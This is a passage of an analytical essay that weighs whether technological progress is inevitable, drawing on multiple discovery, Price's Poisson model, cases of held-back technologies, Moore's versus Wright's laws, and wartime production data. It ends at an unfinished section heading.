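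The evidence that connected populations maintain more technology is fairly good from the Pacific islands and laboratory experiments, but weak from Tasmania, which is a single case with other reasonable explanations.

### Implications for minds and for technology

On the culture account, human achievement supports the claim about minds much less than it seemed to. Soares's curves for airspeed and carrying capacity measure the output of a tradition with millions of contributors. A person alone in a forest can no more fly than a chimpanzee can. If accumulated culture made those curves turn upward, they are not evidence that the human brain had begun a new kind of thinking shortly before.

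Part of Ruthenis's argument still stands, because culture explains why there was rocket engineering to learn, but not why brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers could learn it. That breadth of ability belongs to individual minds, and natural selection never rewarded most of it. Ruthenis could fairly say that culture supplied the knowledge, but only a general mind could use it. An opponent could reply that people have used notation, diagrams and years of schooling to fit what they teach to the brains they have, so the match between human minds and human knowledge is partly their own work. It is hard to settle this from human history, because every culture on record has relied on the same species of brain.

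For the claim about technology, Henrich's model has an odd feature. If a and b never change, a skill either improves for ever or declines for ever, and simple crafts in Tasmania should have grown steadily more refined. A natural repair is to suppose that better techniques are harder to copy, so that the loss a rises in proportion to skill, as a = kz. Skill then settles at

z = (b/k)(0.577 + ln N)

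As long as k is small, this level is an attractor. A society above it loses more in copying than its best learners can restore, and one below it improves. But the level depends on how many people are in contact, and is about 50% higher with 400,000 learners than with 4,000. A rise in sea level can therefore lower it by cutting people off from one another, without any change in physics, logic or human intelligence. In this model, societies do tend toward a definite level of technology, but geography and history help determine what that level is.

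Tasmania is also a rare case in which we can see whether a lost capability comes back. Fishing had not returned after some 3,500 years, or about 140 generations, when British colonisation began in 1803 and ended the island's isolation. If Tasmanians lost a useful skill, rather than giving it up because they had better food, its long absence counts against any version of the channelled view that expects societies of any size to recover such skills within a few thousand years. A defender of the channelled view can also restrict the claim to large, connected populations. The whole Tasmanian record is compatible with that version. Testing it requires checking whether large societies that developed separately, such as those of the Americas and Eurasia, arrived at the same inventions.

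## Inventions made more than once, and inventions left unused

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base much of their argument about technology on the comparison between the Americas and Eurasia. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They hold that the "tech tree", the branching sequence in which each invention makes others possible, is "discovered, not forged". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the stream's arrival at the valley floor.

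They support this by observing that isolated societies develop the same basic technologies when they face similar problems, and that inventors who have never heard of each other often produce the same thing at about the same time. The conclusion suits their business. The essay argues that full automation is unavoidable and desirable, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the examples. Luke Drago, who wrote a long rebuttal, also has a stake. He co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs and wants talent and money to go into tools that assist workers instead of replacing them.

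### Farming, writing and wheels in separate hemispheres

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless had in common, including irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency, the number zero, stone monuments, hereditary nobles and tax officials.

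Farming is the strongest case of this kind. People in the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea all domesticated local plants, with no sign that they learned the idea from one another. They all did so within roughly the last 12,000 years, although humans had lived by hunting and gathering for far longer. The timing probably has a shared cause, the warmer and steadier climate that followed the last ice age. But the climate only made farming possible, and the fact that so many separate groups then took it up is some evidence for the channelled view.

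For most of the other items, there are fewer independent cases than the list suggests. The Spanish got zero from Arabic mathematics, which had taken it from India. Barnett and colleagues also cite Egypt and Mesopotamia as separate inventors of writing, but the two regions were in contact, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians borrowed the idea. Wheeled vehicles probably spread across Eurasia from one or a few places. In practice, there are two or three trials of each invention, one of them covering all of connected Eurasia.

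The order in which inventions appeared is a stricter test, and the claim about technology does poorly on it. In Mesopotamia, people smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone wrote. In Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and northern Central America, writing came first, also by about a thousand years. Maya scribes used a zero in cities that masons had built with stone tools. Near Eastern farmers lived in villages long before they made pottery, while hunter-gatherers in China fired pots some 20,000 years ago, long before anyone there farmed. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people, with censuses and labour taxes, and kept their records on knotted cords. None of these steps had to come before the others, and different societies took them in different orders. The order that does hold up, with farming before cities and cities before large empires, is mostly one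 in which each step depends on the last.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago concentrates on the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, usually described as toys, but had no carts or potter's wheels. They had good roads, including one of more than sixty miles that the Maya built in an almost straight line from the city of Coba. The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals rather than to pull carts.

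The point about llamas is weak, because llamas are small and Inca roads used steps on many slopes. The wheelbarrow is a better example. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years, but they seem not to have widely adopted the wheelbarrow until around 1200, about a thousand years after the Chinese. So people can have all the parts for a simple and useful device and still not make it, or not use it, for a very long time.

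Barnett and colleagues could answer that they expect convergence only among societies with similar problems and resources. This qualification is sensible, but it concedes a large role to accident. Horses died out in the Americas around 10,000 years ago. If that is why nobody there built wagons, their extinction altered the course of technology across two continents, much as a rise in sea level may have done in Tasmania.

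### Inventions made at the same time

Barnett and colleagues' other evidence comes from inventors working on the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passing an electric current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day, and Gray's notice of a very similar design was the thirty-ninth.

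For a century, sociologists have collected examples of discoveries and inventions made more than once. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded from this pattern that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have built up and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He added that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half.

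*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, quotes a bolder claim from 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining, and that often someone else would have made the discovery if the first discoverer had not published. This must be true in some cases, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any discovery made only once can be counted as a duplicate that publication prevented.

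The famous pairs were also less isolated than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Bell and Gray knew about each other, and Bell wrote in an 1874 letter that they were in a neck-and-neck race over a related telegraph device. Whittle's jet engine patent was public from 1932, and historians disagree about whether von Ohain had seen it. Héroult had read a French chemist's book on aluminium as a schoolboy, and Hall's chemistry teacher had studied in Göttingen, where one of the first people to isolate the metal taught. Hall and Héroult both benefited from the electric generators of the 1880s, which had made large currents affordable.

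In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), Simonton, a psychologist who has studied multiple discovery since the 1970s, gives further examples of discoverers who knew of earlier work. Chester Moore Hall devised a lens free of colour distortion in about 1728 and kept it secret. Thirty years later John Dollond patented the same kind of lens, but only after hearing about Hall's and so learning that it was possible. Lists of people who discovered oxygen sometimes include Antoine Lavoisier, who had already heard about the gas from the other two discoverers, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes how half-formed ideas also move through a scientific community as gossip and casual remarks until they reach somebody ready to use them, who may not realise where they came from.

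Simonton also objects that many of the duplicates on the lists are different inventions. Newton and Leibniz both created calculus, but Newton's version was so awkward that, in Simonton's view, it held back English mathematics for more than a century. The early steam turbines differed so much in design that they count as one invention only under a very general label, and a historian who uses broader labels will find more duplicates.

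The importance of these objections depends on the version of the contingent view at issue. One version holds that the world needed Hall to get cheap aluminium. Héroult's independent invention of the same process shows that it didn't, even though both men relied on the same chemistry and generators. Another version holds that a differently organised civilisation might never have reached cheap aluminium. Hall and Héroult count as only one case against this version, because they belonged to a single scientific community with shared books, teachers and machines. Simultaneous inventions are therefore good evidence that individuals are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that institutions are.

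### The chance model

Even independent duplicates do not prove that a discovery was inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why with a thought experiment. A tree has 1,000 apples, and 1,000 blindfolded people each grab one at random. Sometimes several people grab the same apple, and some apples are left untouched.

The number of hands on an apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, which applies when there are many chances for something to happen and each is unlikely to succeed. If the average number of hands per apple is m, the probability of exactly k hands is

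P(k) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

Here m is 1, so P(0) and P(1) both equal 1/e, or about 0.37, which leaves about 0.26 for two or more hands. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more.

Every apple in this orchard had a 37% chance of being left on the tree, including those that three people grabbed, and the contested apples were no easier to find than the others. But a historian would see only the 632 apples that somebody grabbed. Since more than one person grabbed 42% of those, the historian could easily but wrongly conclude that apples get picked whoever does the picking. In the same way, if attempts on each ripe idea average one, we should see frequent duplicates even though more than a third of ideas go unfound.

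Price compared the model's predictions with Merton's count of multiple discoveries. The model predicts 184 apples grasped by two hands, 61 by three and 15 by four. Merton counted 179 discoveries made twice, 51 made three times and 17 made four times. Simonton summarises his later tests in *Abstracts 1-199*. In 1978 he reported that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. The following year he compared three explanations using 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

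The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) took Simonton's findings as support for inevitability, because they suggest that inventors are interchangeable. But interchangeable inventors can still leave inventions unmade, just as the pickers in the orchard are perfectly interchangeable and still leave hundreds of apples on the tree.

The chance model has a weakness of its own, which is that nobody can count the discoveries that nobody made. The figure of 37% comes from the model, and a very different model fits Merton's list about as well. Suppose that somebody is certain to find every idea, but news of the discovery travels slowly. Before it arrives, an average of two-thirds of a person per idea finishes the same work independently. If the number of these extra finders follows a Poisson distribution, the results look like this, with each row scaled to 100 discoveries made exactly twice:

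| | Made twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Ideas nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded pickers | 100 | 33 | 8 | 2 | 37% |
| Certain discovery, slow news | 100 | 33 | 7 | 1 | 0% |
| Merton's list | 100 | 28 | 9 | 3 | unknown |

The two models make almost the same predictions about duplicates but opposite ones about inevitability. When Simonton simulated several versions of the chance process in 1986, they produced the same pattern of duplicates but different numbers of undiscovered ideas. His later claim that the Poisson pattern rules out every deterministic explanation is therefore too strong. His evidence on timing is more useful. The average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about 2 in the twentieth. Simonton attributes this to faster publication, which makes late duplicates rare. Short gaps are thus poor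 evidence that a discovery had become inevitable.

### How often someone else would have done it

Lists of duplicate discoveries leave out those that nobody duplicated, so estimating the rate of duplication requires studies that begin with a whole field. Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?* describes Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists. Of those who answered, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%.

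Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure with better data. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Biologists who work out a protein's shape deposit the result in a central database, usually before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same problem. The rate looks far lower among American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, about one for every 5,000 patents granted over a comparable period.

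Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes a typical paper's idea, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 67% to 54% (0.98^20 to 0.97^20). This assumes that the annual chance stays constant, but later advances could make a missed idea easier to find.

Brian Potter reached a very different figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt. Seventy-two, or 38% of the total, had at least two successes or near-successes. Stainless steel had seven separate discoverers in four countries. The rate varied little between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

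Importance probably explains much of the difference. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein would attract, using only what scientists knew before starting work, and found that the more promising proteins drew many more teams. The most popular group of proteins received nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In Price's orchard, this would mean that some apples are much larger than others and the pickers can see them. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being duplicated each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main developments in science and technology would probably have happened anyway, but that the smaller ones could easily have been different.

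The 38% figure may be too high. Historians look harder for the forgotten rivals of a famous inventor than for those of an obscure one. Potter also had to judge whether each effort was independent, and he generally accepted published claims that it was. He left out Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, but other cases were less clear. His list also omits any equally important inventions that nobody has made yet.

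Some recent studies use "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs in the medical literature by looking for papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same bracket. He notes in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs match more closely than others. His method only works for papers with enough citations, so it cannot show how often twin discoveries occur in science as a whole.

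Teams that make the same discovery can also have read much of the same work. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) counts two papers as twins only if they appeared in the same year, have no authors in common and share at least half their references. This is a reasonable way to find papers on the same problem, but it guarantees that the teams' reading overlapped. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) looks for twins by how later papers cite them. Its researchers examined 80 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, so only 34 were independent.

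*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes simultaneous discovery to a shared cultural field. A person's language, training and reading determine which ideas are easy for them to reach, and people with similar backgrounds search among the same ideas. If this is right, isolating researchers from one another should lead them to explore different ideas.

Wars have tested what happens when scientists are cut off from each other. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85% from its prewar level. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps. Before 1914, American titles were about as similar to German ones as to each other, but they became less similar to the German ones every year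 until the war ended. The Cold War separation lasted longer. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

This is evidence for the contingent view, at least over a few decades. But titles only show what people chose to study, so the two camps might still have agreed wherever they studied the same question. Clancy suggests testing this by counting how many of the hundred most important Soviet results that stayed behind the Iron Curtain had a Western equivalent, but nobody seems to have done so.

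The deaths of leading scientists offer a way to check whether individuals matter. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. In a larger study from 2019, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen compared the fields of 452 leading scientists who died early with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After the death, collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

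The newcomers took the fields in new and apparently good directions. If nature set the agenda, we might expect them to have carried on where the star left off. So a single person can affect what a field works on for years, even if the field can progress without that person. These studies count papers and citations, so they do not show whether anyone later made the particular discoveries that the dead scientists would have made.

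### Inventions that came early or disappeared

Barnett and colleagues also claim that technologies usually emerge soon after they become possible. Their modern example is GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's sales that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is a short gap, but one example cannot establish a general rule. A hot-air balloon needs only fire and a large bag of light cloth or paper, and people had both for many centuries before the Montgolfier brothers flew one in 1783.

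Drago's best example of a long gap is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device that Greek craftsmen built in the second or first century BC to predict the movements of the Sun and Moon. He notes that nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Greek world was large and well connected, so a small population cannot explain this loss, though it might explain the losses in Tasmania. The device does not seem to have led to any industry, which fits the contingent view, on which an invention needs customers and institutions as well as working parts.

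Complex gearing eventually reappeared in the astronomical clocks of medieval Europe, but it isn't clear that this was an independent rediscovery. A simpler geared calendar survives from the Byzantine Empire of around AD 500, and the scholar al-Biruni described a very similar one about five centuries later. Some of the knowledge may have passed from workshop to workshop throughout.

Roman concrete is a weaker example, because its recovery owed something to the original. Written instructions by the Roman architect Vitruvius survived, and when John Smeaton needed a mortar that would set under water for a lighthouse in the 1750s, he mixed lime with volcanic ash from Italy, as the Romans had done. The gap was also closer to 1,300 years than to the nearly two millennia Drago gives, because builders used the concrete until late in the Roman Empire.

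An invention can also appear early in one place and have less effect there than it does elsewhere. Chinese printers had movable type in the eleventh century, some 400 years before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of different characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. Carved blocks therefore remained the better method in China for most purposes. The effect of movable type depended on a writing system that people had adopted long before for unrelated reasons.

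None of these cases refutes the claim that useful inventions eventually arrive, because, as Drago objects, the claim has no deadline. He also distinguishes spreading an invention from making it. Europeans brought wheels to Mexico, so the many wheels in modern Mexico City do not show that Mesoamericans would have developed carts.

### Technologies people have held back

If technology follows a fixed course, deliberate attempts to stop it should fail. Barnett and colleagues list several that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but did not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway.

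Barnett and colleagues argue that neither nuclear power nor human cloning is a proper test of whether people can hold back a technology, though both look like successful restraint. Countries can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job for a similar price. Cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago. They think the proper test is a technology that has no substitute and gives an immediate advantage, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to prevent it.

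The reply about substitutes fits nuclear power reasonably well. France came to generate most of its electricity from reactors, Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023. The three countries had access to the same physics and similar wealth, so the difference came from politics. But most technologies have substitutes, and if societies are free to choose wherever a tolerable alternative exists, they can choose much of their technology. The essay opens with the much broader claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies regardless of its choices, and Drago is right that the reply abandons that claim.

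The rarity of human cloning is little evidence for either view, because low demand and obvious danger might have kept it rare even without laws against it. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds for a child.

Nuclear weapons spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen or more countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned programmes that might have produced them. Treaties, alliances and pressure from the great powers evidently had some effect, even though no other weapon could take the bomb's place. The bombs that were built were not all independent inventions, since the first Soviet device closely followed an American design that spies had obtained.

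Still, this record supports Barnett and colleagues on a narrower point. A single state can bring a weapon into existence even if every other capable state refrains from building it. Restraint has limited the number of nuclear powers but has never brought it back to zero.

Two older cases fit their rule poorly. Japanese armies adopted firearms after Portuguese traders arrived in 1543 and used them to great effect. From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa government tightly controlled gun-making, and production shrank for some two centuries. Guns never vanished from Japan, but a technology with a clear military advantage stopped advancing there. The second case is printing, which Barnett and colleagues themselves give as an example of a technology that nobody could stop. It spread slowly to the Ottoman Empire, a large and powerful neighbour of the European states that already had it.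 The empire had no press producing Turkish books for Muslim readers until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much of that delay was due to prohibition and how much to weak demand and the interests of scribes.

Japan's restraint lasted while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and it collapsed after American warships appeared in 1853. This suggests that competition matters at least as much as the lack of a substitute. A government without serious rivals can hold a technology back for generations, but rivals will tend to build it if they can gain an advantage quickly. The level of competition depends on politics and geography, which are open to change on the contingent view.

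Drago's most serious charge is that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable. On their view, if people develop a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they do not, the advantage must have been too small or too slow. The criticism is fair, because the essay sorts its examples after their outcomes are known. But researchers could test the rule by asking judges who did not know the outcomes to rate a set of past technologies on how quickly they would pay off, how large the advantage was and whether anything else could serve the same purpose. Barnett and colleagues would be wrong if technologies with high ratings often stayed undeveloped for decades despite competition.

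People can also speed up a technology, and Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments paid for research and subsidised buyers, notably in Germany from 2000, and manufacturers, above all in China, greatly expanded production. The price of panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, and solar power is now among the cheapest sources of electricity in many places. Drago overstates renewables' share of all electricity as close to half, when the world share is about a third.

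Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this, because energy has substitutes and a later generation could still have exploited sunlight and silicon. On their view, the subsidies at most made solar power cheap sooner. Whether they did even that depends on why panels became cheaper. If the price fell because factories gained experience by making more panels, governments brought cheap solar power forward, perhaps by decades, by paying for the early orders. If it fell mainly because related science and manufacturing improved year after year, much of the same decline would have happened without the subsidies.

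## Computer chips and wartime factories: does progress follow time or effort?

The question of whether solar panels became cheaper with time or with work applies to every technology. Computer chips improved at nearly the same rate for about half a century, which makes them look like the best evidence for the strictest version of the channelled view, in which extra effort makes little difference.

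### Moore's law and the researchers behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moore's law now refers to the trend in the number of transistors on a computer's main processor. From 1971 that number doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year (ln 2 divided by 2). On a logarithmic scale the growth is close to a straight line, even through several recessions and the decline of many of the firms that began it.

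Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep the line straight. They added up the research spending of the main chip companies and equipment makers, including early leaders such as Fairchild that have since faded. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree, so that rising salaries wouldn't count as rising effort. The result is roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired, though some of it went on equipment.

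By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues show that the increase could be from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research counts as work on chips. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. The main risk is that the records miss some early research, which would exaggerate the rise. Ideas borrowed from other fields are less of a concern, because they would have made chip researchers look more productive over time, but measured productivity fell.

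These numbers are awkward for the view that Moore's law ran by itself, but they don't refute it. Bloom and colleagues assume that research causes progress, and infer that each researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. Someone who believes in a fixed timetable could say instead that chips would have improved anyway, and that the extra researchers achieved little because rival companies were racing toward the same advances. It is hard to believe that dozens of firms paid for so much useless research over four decades. But effort and progress both rose smoothly, and there is no chip industry with a constant number of researchers to compare against.

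The line may also be smooth because the industry worked to a shared schedule. Chip companies treated the doubling as a target, and from the 1990s they published joint roadmaps listing the advances they would need and when. A company that makes lenses for chip factories has to know years ahead how fine a pattern its customers will want to print. If everyone plans for an advance by the same date, it will tend to arrive then, provided it is feasible and somebody pays for it. A steady curve is therefore useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the money had stopped.

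Some economists reject the description of ideas as "harder to find". A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asked why anyone should expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling the density of chips, when each doubling adds as many transistors as all the previous ones together. The objection is reasonable. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added to a chip each year, per researcher, still rose about 165,000-fold. Whether research became less productive depends on whether we count transistors or doublings.

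The findings for the rest of the economy are also disputed. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in crop breeding, medicine and most of the companies they studied. But Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research, though they grow less than they used to after allowing for their patents. Patents vary greatly in value, so this doesn't settle the dispute. Neither objection changes the fact that the chip industry's research effort grew enormously while Moore's law held.

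### Two formulas for falling costs

Economists who study costs have run into the same difficulty. One of their two main formulas generalises Moore's law to any product whose cost c falls exponentially with time t:

c = B e^(−mt)

Here B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. The other formula comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who reported in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper as factories built more of them. In Wright's law, cost falls as a power of x, the total number of units produced so far:

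c = B x^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production lowers the cost by about 20%, which is roughly what Wright found. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing the job, so economists call x "experience".

The two formulas have opposite implications for policy. On Moore's, a government that buys more of a product cannot make it cheaper any sooner. On Wright's it can. But suppose that total production itself grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's formula gives

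c = B (e^(gt))^(−w) = B e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's formula with m = wg. Anyone who sees only the falling cost and rising production can't tell which formula produced them.

Suppose production of solar panels doubles every three years and their cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Moore's and Wright's formulas then give the same predictions, because panels become 26% cheaper both every three years and with every doubling of production. If a subsidy doubles the growth rate of production, then after twelve more years panels would cost 30% of their pre-subsidy price on Moore's formula and 9% on Wright's.

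Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a certain year, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The difference between the two laws was small compared with the differences in how predictable the technologies were. The two laws performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined time with experience, but it fitted the past well and predicted the future badly, a common result when the data cannot separate two causes.

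*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used more data of the same kind and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too.

The trends are also less regular than they look on a chart. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. In this kind of model, the logarithm of cost falls by a typical amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and nothing later cancels the shock. After a bad year, cost resumes its usual rate of decline, but from a higher level than the earlier trend implied. Costs therefore tend to fall, but nothing in the model pulls them back to a set path the way friction brings every pendulum to rest at the same point.

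The best evidence that progress follows time comes from *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014), which examined 28 areas of technology. Performance rose exponentially with time in all of them, including those where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. It followed the number of patents as well as it followed time in fewer than half. If patents are a good measure of effort, this suggests that progress can stay steady while effort does not. But companies patent more or less for legal and commercial reasons, so patents may be a poor measure of effort, and a poor measure would fit badly even if effort caused all the progress.

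A further problem is that falling costs raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that this generally makes experience look more powerful than it is. For example, a product's cost might fall by 5% a year for reasons unconnected with experience. If demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, production grows by 10% a year. A researcher comparing cost with experience would then see cost fall by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production, even though experience caused none of the fall.

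### American war production

To separate the effects of time from those of experience, researchers need a period when production changed abruptly for reasons other than cost, such as the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting. An official review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output of many weapons rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not follow an exponential curve.

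Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this episode to estimate both effects at once. Their formula multiplies Wright's law by Moore's, with Z for experience:

c = c₀ Z^(−b) e^(−at)

Taking logarithms and comparing one month with the next gives

change in log c = −a − b × (change in log Z)

The constant a measures how fast costs fell regardless of how much a factory had built, and b measures the effect of experience. A plant that builds 100 vehicles in its first month and 100 in its second has doubled its experience. Once it has built 3,000, another 100 adds only about 3%. Costs should therefore fall quickly during the early surge and then more slowly if experience matters, but by the same percentage every month if only time matters.

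Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why one product is not enough to tell whether progress follows time or experience. Monthly output peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This counts against the idea that the savings came simply from running a large production line. But either time or experience could explain them, since both kept increasing after the peak.

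Lafond and colleagues therefore assembled three much larger datasets. The first has monthly figures for the labour used to build 152 types of aircraft, ships and vehicles, some counted separately for each plant. The second has the cost of 523 military products near the start and end of the war, taken partly from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for branches of the War Department. The table gives their main estimates.

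| Data | Average fall per month | Fall for each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Averaged across the three, time and experience each account for about half of the decline. This is evidence against both the strict channelled view, on which b should be zero, and the opposite extreme, in which a product gets cheaper only through work on that product.

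The three sets of data are not equally convincing. In the contract prices, the separate effects of time and experience are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also left out the Quartermaster branch, whose prices rose. There is a reason to leave it out, since it bought ordinary goods such as clothing that factories had long experience of making, but doing so removes the least favourable case. The labour figures cover more months and more products, but new machinery can reduce labour without reducing total cost by as much. Peter Thompson found in 2001 that new machinery explained most of the improvement in building Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the war.

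Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much experience factories had before the war. American companies had built roughly 60,000 planes before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that prior experience with each aircraft model equaled 20% of its wartime production. Other assumptions often attributed more of the progress to time and less to experience, but time's share exceeded about 70% only under implausible assumptions.

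The word "experience" covers more than practice. Factories that built more also tended to do more research and buy more equipment, and the effects of these can't be separated in the wartime records. This hardly matters to the question of time against effort, since all of them are forms of work on a product, but it does matter to a government deciding whether to buy solar panels or pay for laboratories.

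In the labour data, the time trend is a fall of about 23% a year, far faster than American manufacturing usually improves in peacetime. Part of that fall may come from work that people did elsewhere in the war effort, through better machine tools, shared methods and federal research. Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to the formula and found no consistent effect, but total war production is a crude measure of what one factory could learn from another. If spillovers do explain part of the trend, effort contributed more than the half implied by the table.

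The wartime results do not carry over directly to every product. Factories mostly built large numbers of a fixed design, whereas solar panels and chips have gone through many designs. Effects also varied widely between products, and experience sometimes fails to lower costs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of cost forecasts for clean energy, discusses nuclear reactors, which became more expensive in several countries as utilities built more of them, though South Korea seems to have avoided this. Solar panels have long become cheaper as production grows, so the war is a more encouraging precedent for them than for reactors. If solar panels resemble the average wartime product, subsidies made solar power cheap sooner, but much of the fall in price would have happened without the subsidies.

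### What happens when effort stops growing

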